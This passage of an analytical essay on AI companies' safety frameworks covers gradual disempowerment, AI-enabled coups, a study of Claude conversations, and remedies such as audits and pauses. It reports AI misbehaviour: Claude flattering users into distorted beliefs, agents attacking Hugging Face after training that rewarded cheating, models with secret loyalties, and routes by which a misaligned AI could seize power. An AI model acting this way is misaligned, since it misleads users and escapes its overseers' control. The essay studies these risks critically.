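Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that accounts like this one treat technology as the main cause of social change, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise both for and against AI, and thinks conflict over the prospect of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

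Kulveit and colleagues expect many attempts at resistance to backfire. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for money on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

The example shows that a remedy can have a serious drawback, not that every remedy would fail. Jedlička's objection therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it leaves open who would win the conflict. People have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, so the outcome may depend heavily on how early people start to object.

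A related objection is that society can deal with the problem when it appears. The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process will be easier to understand once it has begun, and that people could use powerful AI to help them respond. A coup or an AI takeover might not give people that chance, so the post suggests working on those dangers first.

A slow harm gives people time to respond only if they notice it and agree that it is a harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes a scenario in which governments keep diverting their attention to visible emergencies while people's role in the economy shrinks. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend. The paper gives no evidence that governments will behave this way, though most people would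 find it plausible that visible emergencies would keep distracting them.

Other critics think the solution is technical. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the problem would be solved by corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, although researchers disagree about what this requires. Kulveit and colleagues consider control over individual systems insufficient, because institutions can drift even if every system does what its operator asks. A bank's AI could accept every correction from the bank and still help the bank replace its staff. A stronger kind of corrigibility might make the AI warn people about the wider effects, but somebody would still have to act on the warning.

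Another LessWrong commenter wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to give more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims. The complaint is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence would be critically compromised as an open research question. Until someone can identify those points, it will be hard to say what evidence would refute the argument.

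### A coup with fewer accomplices

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a related danger, in which people deliberately use AI to seize power. It explains that today even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. A coup can collapse when soldiers refuse to fire or officials stay at home. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

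The authors identify three things that would make a coup easier. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system that other people trust. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and the authors think that even established democracies are at risk.

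Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last route might take years and happen without violence.

The premise about accomplices is sound, but the rest of the argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. AI has come furthest in cyberattack, where Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical level. Holding a country is a much bigger job and would probably require machines that can do the work of soldiers and police.

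Someone using AI to stage a coup would also have to control the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one view was that a successful human coup would at least suggest that alignment was working, since the AI had handed over the power it seized. The reply was that such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the seizure and couldn't easily have people supervise it.

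Better alignment might help someone who plans to misuse AI, because obedient machines are safer than disobedient ones only if the person in command is trustworthy. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, though it holds that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

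Most companies' lists leave out coups as well as slow harms, but coups are sudden, so their omission needs a different explanation. One reason is that companies' misuse thresholds mostly concern outsiders who get help from a model. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, which would not cover a coup ordered by the head of an AI company. Such a coup would not be misalignment either, because the AI would be obeying, or a structural risk, because it would not have happened if one person had behaved differently. Shah and colleagues do say that their four groups of risks are not exhaustive.

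A quick coup might kill a few dozen people and damage little property, so it would fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm even if a country lost its democracy for good. The European Code mentions concentration of power, but only among the further risks that companies should consider.

Companies' usual safeguards could make this danger worse. When a model becomes dangerous, developers tend to restrict its strongest abilities to a few trusted people. This protects against criminals but also creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. They recommend sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, auditing models for secret loyalties and enforcing rules against misuse inside AI projects. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Developers would have to choose carefully whom to share with, because each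 additional organisation with access gives thieves another target.

### Looking for disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure a slow harm of this kind. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and two of their co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

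Under one definition, a user is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device is no more disempowered than before.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated that potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The researchers also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message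 Claude had written.

| Type of disempowerment | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements handed to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions handed to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

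These results are also some of the better evidence on how AI might damage shared knowledge. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed too eagerly with what the user already thought, frequently about what someone else was thinking. Some users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. But the study covers individuals' beliefs, so it cannot show whether a whole society is losing its agreement on basic facts, which might happen if AI confirmed a different story for each of millions of people.

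Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially from about June 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users rated these conversations higher than average, except those in which Claude's judgements or actions had visibly replaced the user's own. In those, people often expressed regret. This somewhat supports the claim that competition could push AI companies in the wrong direction, because a less flattering chatbot might get worse ratings. But the users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less flattering reply to the same message.

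Anthropic's training did not seem to push Claude strongly toward or away from disempowering replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts and used a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, to choose among Claude's replies. Selecting higher-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

The rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to one in 2,000 conversations, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported figure. The study could also undercount harm, since it would miss anyone who regretted Claude's advice but never came back to say so. And because it looked at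 each conversation separately, it could not follow a person who became more dependent over a year.

### Measuring work and influence

Employment statistics could give false comfort about a slow harm. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. An economist looking at wages before the collapse would see good news. This result depends on the assumption that AI eventually does every task. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that longer-term effects on employment and education are already gradually building up, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment.

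Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence more directly. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They could also track the complexity of legislation, on the theory that people lose influence over laws they can't understand.

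Most of these figures would be hard to interpret. If AI drafted 90 per cent of a country's laws, its parliament might be approving them with little scrutiny, or its members might have more time to argue about what the laws should do. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call for research on how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence.

### Gradual disempowerment under OpenAI's criteria

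OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk give different results for the two versions of gradual disempowerment.

| Criterion | Relative: people are well off but have little influence | Absolute: people cannot meet basic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Disputed, though researchers have described a causal route | Disputed, and requires more steps |
| Measurable | No test of a model closely tracks it | No test of a model closely tracks it |
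| Severe | Probably not, since nobody need die or lose money | Yes |
| Net new | Yes, at this scale | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Only if people could not regain influence | Only if people could not regain influence |

Slow-building harms most clearly fail the criterion of measurability, because they can depend on how a model is used. The same model could advise officials in one country and replace them in another, and its test scores would be identical.

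OpenAI would have trouble setting a threshold for this risk because researchers cannot yet say how much influence people would have to lose before recovery became impossible. Poor measurement is also a problem, but better statistics about society would not be enough to meet OpenAI's criterion, because they would not be tests of a model.

The criteria are the main obstacle to including gradual harms. OpenAI designed them to find dangers that it can reduce by securing or delaying a particular model, and they are reasonable for that purpose. Delaying one model would do little to stop a change that involves every large employer and government. The severity criterion is harder to defend because it is based on deaths, injuries and money. It would exclude a permanent loss of self-government even if there were a perfect test for it.

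### Are these problems for governments?

There is a good case for leaving slow harms to governments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points to the need for new norms and institutions, which AI companies have neither the power nor the mandate to create. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by tracing a path from widespread AI use to unemployment and poverty. Much of managing this risk would happen after release, through deciding how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. Voters can remove a government that handles this badly, but they can't remove a chief executive. Many would also object to a company withholding a useful product because it disapproved of the social consequences.

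One problem with this division of labour is that governments are among the institutions that might stop needing people. A head of state who wanted to use AI to stay in power would be a poor safeguard against concentrated power. Many governments are also unprepared. The World Internet Conference used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

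Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but the harm may already have happened by the time the data is conclusive. AI companies own much of the relevant data. No government could have carried out the Claude study without Anthropic's cooperation, and only Anthropic can change how it trains Claude in response.

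The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility according to what each organisation controls, what information it has and how well it can respond. On that principle, governments would be responsible for taxes, welfare and employment law. A developer would be responsible for how readily its model flatters users or makes decisions for them, for measuring this across millions of conversations, and for letting outsiders check the results. It would also have to guard against its own leaders giving a model a secret loyalty, since a government may not learn of the loyalty until someone uses it.

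## Are the current frameworks adequate, and what could replace or supplement them?

Current frameworks have led companies to build real safeguards against a few specific dangers. They offer much less protection against dangers nobody has identified, and the companies that wrote the frameworks can largely change them at will. Some proposed remedies, such as slower development, could help even against unforeseen dangers, but all of them have gaps and most depend on the same companies' cooperation.

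### The case for a short list

When Anthropic reviewed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it credited the policy with pushing staff to build safeguards faster. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it switched on the full set of protections in May 2025. Some other developers have built similar filters. Staff might have made less progress on any one danger if the policy had covered a long list of vaguely described ones.

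OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has also affected what the company releases. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI might have found it harder to turn other customers away without a threshold agreed in advance.

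Developers also say other policies deal with lesser harms. One such policy is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In October OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model that followed the Model Spec would help users make their own decisions, which could reduce the kind of dependence that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. But OpenAI says its current models do not fully reflect the new version, and a list of values doesn't specify when the company should delay a release.

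Finally, defenders of the frameworks argue that companies revise them as they learn. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document". When it wrote the first version in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. They now browse the web, run code and operate computers, so a fixed list would be out of date.

Revising a framework can also remove risks from it. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version added sabotage by AI but dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. The new policy gave no reasons for these removals. Six months later, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had reached the highest level of cyber danger on the company's scale.

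### Do frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and argued that a list of foreseeable dangers cannot justify building frontier AI. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but was not written on the institute's behalf.

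Their argument starts from the worst possible outcome. Engineers know roughly how much harm a bridge collapse could do, because it can't kill a billion people. AI developers themselves talk about human extinction, and nobody can put a reliable limit on the harm AI could cause. The risks that current frameworks leave out may therefore matter more than the ones they list.

Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and takes precautions against those they still can't detect. The frameworks attempt the first, do a little of the second, and largely omit the third. SaferAI found much the same gap when it scored twelve frameworks later that year.

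Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company promised a compelling case that none of the threat models it had left out posed a substantial risk. It also said it had left out persuasion because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that failing to understand a danger is no evidence that it is small.

They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they have missed a dangerous ability, failed to detect one, or failed to contain it, and to stop if that total exceeds the expected benefits. Suppose a company puts the known risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe it has overlooked at 1 per cent. Halving the known risk would lower the total only from 1.1 to 1.05 per cent, so better tests for listed dangers would achieve little.

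An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the second figure. NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure, but it can test parts and study past flights. No such data exist for a danger that nobody has imagined. Collman and colleagues accept that the figure may be a guess, but they think a published guess is better than a hidden assumption because critics can challenge it.

The critics are right that a company should disclose its guess, but the guess would make a poor rule for stopping because two reasonable people could differ by a factor of a hundred. The decision would then depend on whom the company asked. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports after this criticism, and they partly address it by assessing overall risk and weighing that risk against the benefits.

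Collman and colleagues also believe that creating artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their point about lists does not depend on that belief.

### Should a careless competitor change the rules?

OpenAI and Google can both take a competitor's weaker safeguards into account when they set their own. Critics worry that this could lower standards across the industry. Suppose one company releases a model with poor filters. A second relaxes its own filters until they are only slightly better, and a third then compares itself with the second. Each company can say it added little risk.

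Anthropic's policy shows how such a clause can broaden. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic's starting point has been a lower level of protection, and it plans to go much further only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead.

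The companies' defence is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This makes sense for misuse, since a criminal can choose the least careful developer. It doesn't work for a model's own misconduct, because an agent that escapes from one company's test can do damage however lax the other companies are.

A competitor clause can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and if the costs are comparable. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to adopt the same rule.

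### Companies that judge themselves

Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports, which Williams and Freund describe as "grading its own homework". A current example is its threshold for AI research, which Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed, Mowshowitz reports. Anthropic will give its own verdict in a report promised by Sam McCandlish, who is both a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

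A company has a reason to delay declaring that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. Anthropic's old policy created this incentive, which the company gave as one reason for changing it. Anthropic says it still applied the relevant safeguards in doubtful cases. Its staff also know far more about its models than most outsiders do, which is a good reason to involve them in the judgement but not to give them the final word.

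### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues found that the promise to plan for a pause had disappeared by the March 2025 version. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment itself.

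Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies to act.

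Second, governments had moved slowly and come to favour growth and competitiveness over safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had reported that nobody could yet secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have kept its promise by making the higher levels of protection easy to meet, but it said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

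To make up for the change, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Such searches could reveal misconduct that no threshold covers.

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but were giving their own views, first reacted negatively to the new policy. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the public and governments, and would have drawn more attention than a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the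 reports.

Their view of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause improved on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the competitor clause had always given it a way to avoid doing so. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the clause and faced pressure to claim that the added risk was small. They thought it was better to drop the pledge openly, especially as Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections. They said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies responded.

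Their defence of Anthropic's honesty is convincing, but the new policy still lost useful wording that was broad enough to include any kind of catastrophe. Most of the new policy's firm commitments apply when a model reaches a listed threshold, so an unlisted danger may trigger none of them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The company reportedly did so at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as part of a "streamlining" process (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

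OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two accounts differ less than they seem. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes that senior staff now handle the risks subject by subject. The disagreement is over whether this amounts to disbanding the team. The Next Web also admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its version of the story.

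The arrangement may have advantages, because specialists who work beside the engineers can spot a problem sooner than a central team that only reads reports. Many security organisations have made a similar change. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, after the reported reorganisation, so its process could still hold back a model.

The drawback is greatest for unlisted risks. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are its three Tracked Categories, so nobody is obviously responsible for a danger outside them except the head of safety, who has many other duties. In 2023, OpenAI had made the Preparedness team responsible for monitoring and forecasting risks across the whole list.

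### Are the new risks really new?

Other critics think this debate focuses too much on exotic dangers. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that remedies are more readily available. They have spent much of their careers challenging predictions of environmental catastrophe and claim no special knowledge of AI.

They give the example of the Hugging Face attack, which they attribute to decades-old hacking methods, training that rewarded cheating, and weak security. They add that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or testing, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

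The point about testing is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hugging Face was not part of the test. The point also supports one of the main complaints about frameworks, that many of their rules apply only at release. A familiar method can still create a risk the frameworks don't list, such as when hundreds of agents organise themselves to use it.

The writers also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both for a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and for one that ignores its instructions. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this confusion by classifying the first case as misuse.

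The writers argue more convincingly that the attention paid to human extinction has distracted people from more likely disasters, such as those that criminals or governments could cause with AI they fully control.

### Known dangers that still lack safeguards

A 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center examines one of these likelier disasters, a major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help. The researchers call the study a "pre-mortem" because they imagine that the attack has happened and work out how to prevent it. They define a major attack by the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53.

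Co-author Stephen Casper explained the findings in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He expects such an attack to involve either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Commercial developers can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations and ban suspicious users. Casper considers these measures strong when a company uses all of them.

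Open-weight models are much harder to protect. A user can train away a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper says that about 15,000 models altered this way are available on Hugging Face. Open models trail the best commercial ones by about six months.

These findings show that frameworks are limited even for listed risks, because each one binds only the company that wrote it. Even if one company protects a dangerous model perfectly, a similar model without protection may be free to download half a year later. Neither better lists nor a better search for unknown dangers would solve this.

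Most risk lists leave out conventional terrorism, though it is a known danger. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction although guns and explosives kill thousands of people every year. Terrorist attacks often fail because of technical mistakes or poor logistics, and AI can help attackers avoid both. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed five people, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, and he attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning.

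An attack on the scale of Oklahoma City would fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. It would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but advice on ordinary explosives is not one of the ways of causing harm that the law lists. Companies deal with requests for such advice through their usage policies, which are supposed to cover harms outside the frameworks.

Those policies do not always work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government. The article's author also interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group. They described using AI to make bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks.

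These accounts show that terrorists use AI, but not how many more people they have killed as a result. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, a framework designed to detect one large jump in ability could miss this effect.

Time spent looking for unknown dangers leaves less for known ones, which is some reason to put known dangers first. But some known dangers are also missing from the frameworks. Conventional terrorism is one, and a company could add it without any search.

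### Which remedies work against an unnamed risk?

The proposed remedies differ in whether someone has to identify a danger before they can help.

| Remedy | Must someone name the risk first? | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | Yes | Signatories to the EU Code |
| Safety cases | Usually | Google at its critical levels; OpenAI during training |
| Triggers based on general capability | No | California, to decide which models its law covers; OpenAI, to decide which models to monitor |
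| Outside evaluators and audits | Not if they can choose what to examine | Anthropic and OpenAI; Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | No, if the rule describes the harm rather than its cause | The EU, in broad terms; three American states, mostly for named types of incident |
| Social resilience | No | Governments and companies, in part |
| Slower development | No | OpenAI, in short pauses |

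Longer lists would help most with documented harms that companies have chosen to leave out. Brobst wants AI companies to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to consider how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. When regulators write the list, they can include risks that Maynard's four filters would remove from a company's own list. But each addition takes staff time, and no list can include a danger nobody has thought of.

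### Safety cases

A safety case requires the developer to argue that a model is safe, so missing evidence counts against the model. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, the developer can usually go ahead unless tests suggest that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic used to promise an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of automated AI research to an acceptable level. In its 2026 policy, it instead recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument". Google and OpenAI have kept safety cases in their own procedures.

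Many safety cases argue that a model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, or that a safeguard would stop it. These arguments only cover dangers that someone has identified. A safety case based on containment can also cover unforeseen dangers. For example, if a model in training truly has no route to the internet, it can't attack an outside company online, even by a method nobody has imagined.

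A safety case is only as sound as its assumptions. In July, OpenAI believed that its agents were cut off from the internet, and a safety case written at the time would probably have relied on that belief. Containment is also of little use once a company releases the model to millions of people.

### Triggers based on general capability

A company could tighten its safeguards whenever a model became much more capable overall, without waiting for a test to reveal a specific danger. The trigger might be the computing power used in training, an average score across many benchmarks, or the length of task the model can complete alone. OpenAI's new monitoring rules partly work this way, because they apply to models at least as capable as Sol.

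This approach suits unknown dangers because the company doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. A model that reached the trigger might get a slower release, closer monitoring and several weeks of open-ended testing. If it turned out to be harmless, the company would have lost some time.

The trigger still depends on measuring general capability, which is becoming more difficult. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A general score also doesn't show which safeguards to add, and it would miss harms from weaker models, such as a cheap companion chatbot that makes its users lonelier.

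### Outside evaluators and audits

An outside evaluator can notice a danger that a company has overlooked or would rather not see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine.

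OpenAI's pilot with four assessors followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and the timing of publication. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention the chief executive's earlier, stronger promise of employee-level access.

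These arrangements help with risks that the frameworks don't name only if the evaluators are free to investigate anything that looks strange. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, for example, is to study covert misconduct by models. That work is important, but an evaluator who spends four months on it may never look at how customers come to depend on a chatbot.

Evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they find. In its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the company could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing, which they would not learn from an ordinary company report.

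Money and trust are further problems. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, says that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for this work. It also says that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and evaluators depend on such conversations.

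Evaluators at these companies advise but cannot block a release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a similarly limited role for the US government. A federal agency would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the agency could not stop a release and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

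Anthropic's plan would give evaluators more power, and it partly answers Williams and Freund, who said the company should push harder for regulation. But a regulator would still need reliable tests, and the institute says there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even cyber and CBRN abilities. A government could therefore gain the power to block a model before it has a sound basis for deciding when to use that power.

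### Incident reporting

Reporting rules can reveal an unexpected danger once it has caused harm. They work best when they describe the harm rather than its cause, as the EU Code's rules do, because a company then doesn't have to decide what kind of risk it is dealing with.

Definitions can take years to settle. A 2022 American law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology says that four years later it was still unsettled which incidents count. OpenAI's federal plan uses the phrase "critical safety incident", and the institute expects similar trouble defining it.

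Even a perfect reporting system cannot prevent the first disaster of its kind.

### Making society more resilient

Casper describes the aim of AI risk management as making catastrophic incidents rarer and "more endurable". Making them more endurable doesn't require predicting which model will cause them. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a government or a runaway AI agent. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whether or not AI helped start it.

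Companies can contribute. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 304 critical flaws in Linux, an operating system that many servers run on, and gave the details and proposed fixes to its maintainers. It has also proposed a government resilience strategy covering computing, biological defence and cybersecurity, though public bodies would do most of the work.

Resilience measures have to match the type of damage, even if nobody knows the cause. Backups will not help a country whose voters no longer trust their news, and disease surveillance will not help people who have lost their jobs. Preparation can also take years, while open models may acquire a new ability within months of when it first appears. No preparation would help society recover from the extinction that Collman and colleagues fear.

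### Slower development

Slower development would give people more time to notice an unnamed danger, study it and prepare. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI had already paused some aspects of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

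These pauses were short compared with the recent acceleration. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before would have to pause for half of every year to return to its old average pace. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of its training.

A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead to a less careful one, which was Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge. Amodei made his appeal while METR was still collecting the data that showed how much Anthropic had sped up. A binding agreement among companies or governments would address the risk of slowing down alone, but someone would have to check compliance. Outside evaluators with access to training data could do some of the checking.

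Slower development would also do little about the risks from models that people already use. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, employers could still use existing models to replace trainees, and terrorists could still download those models.
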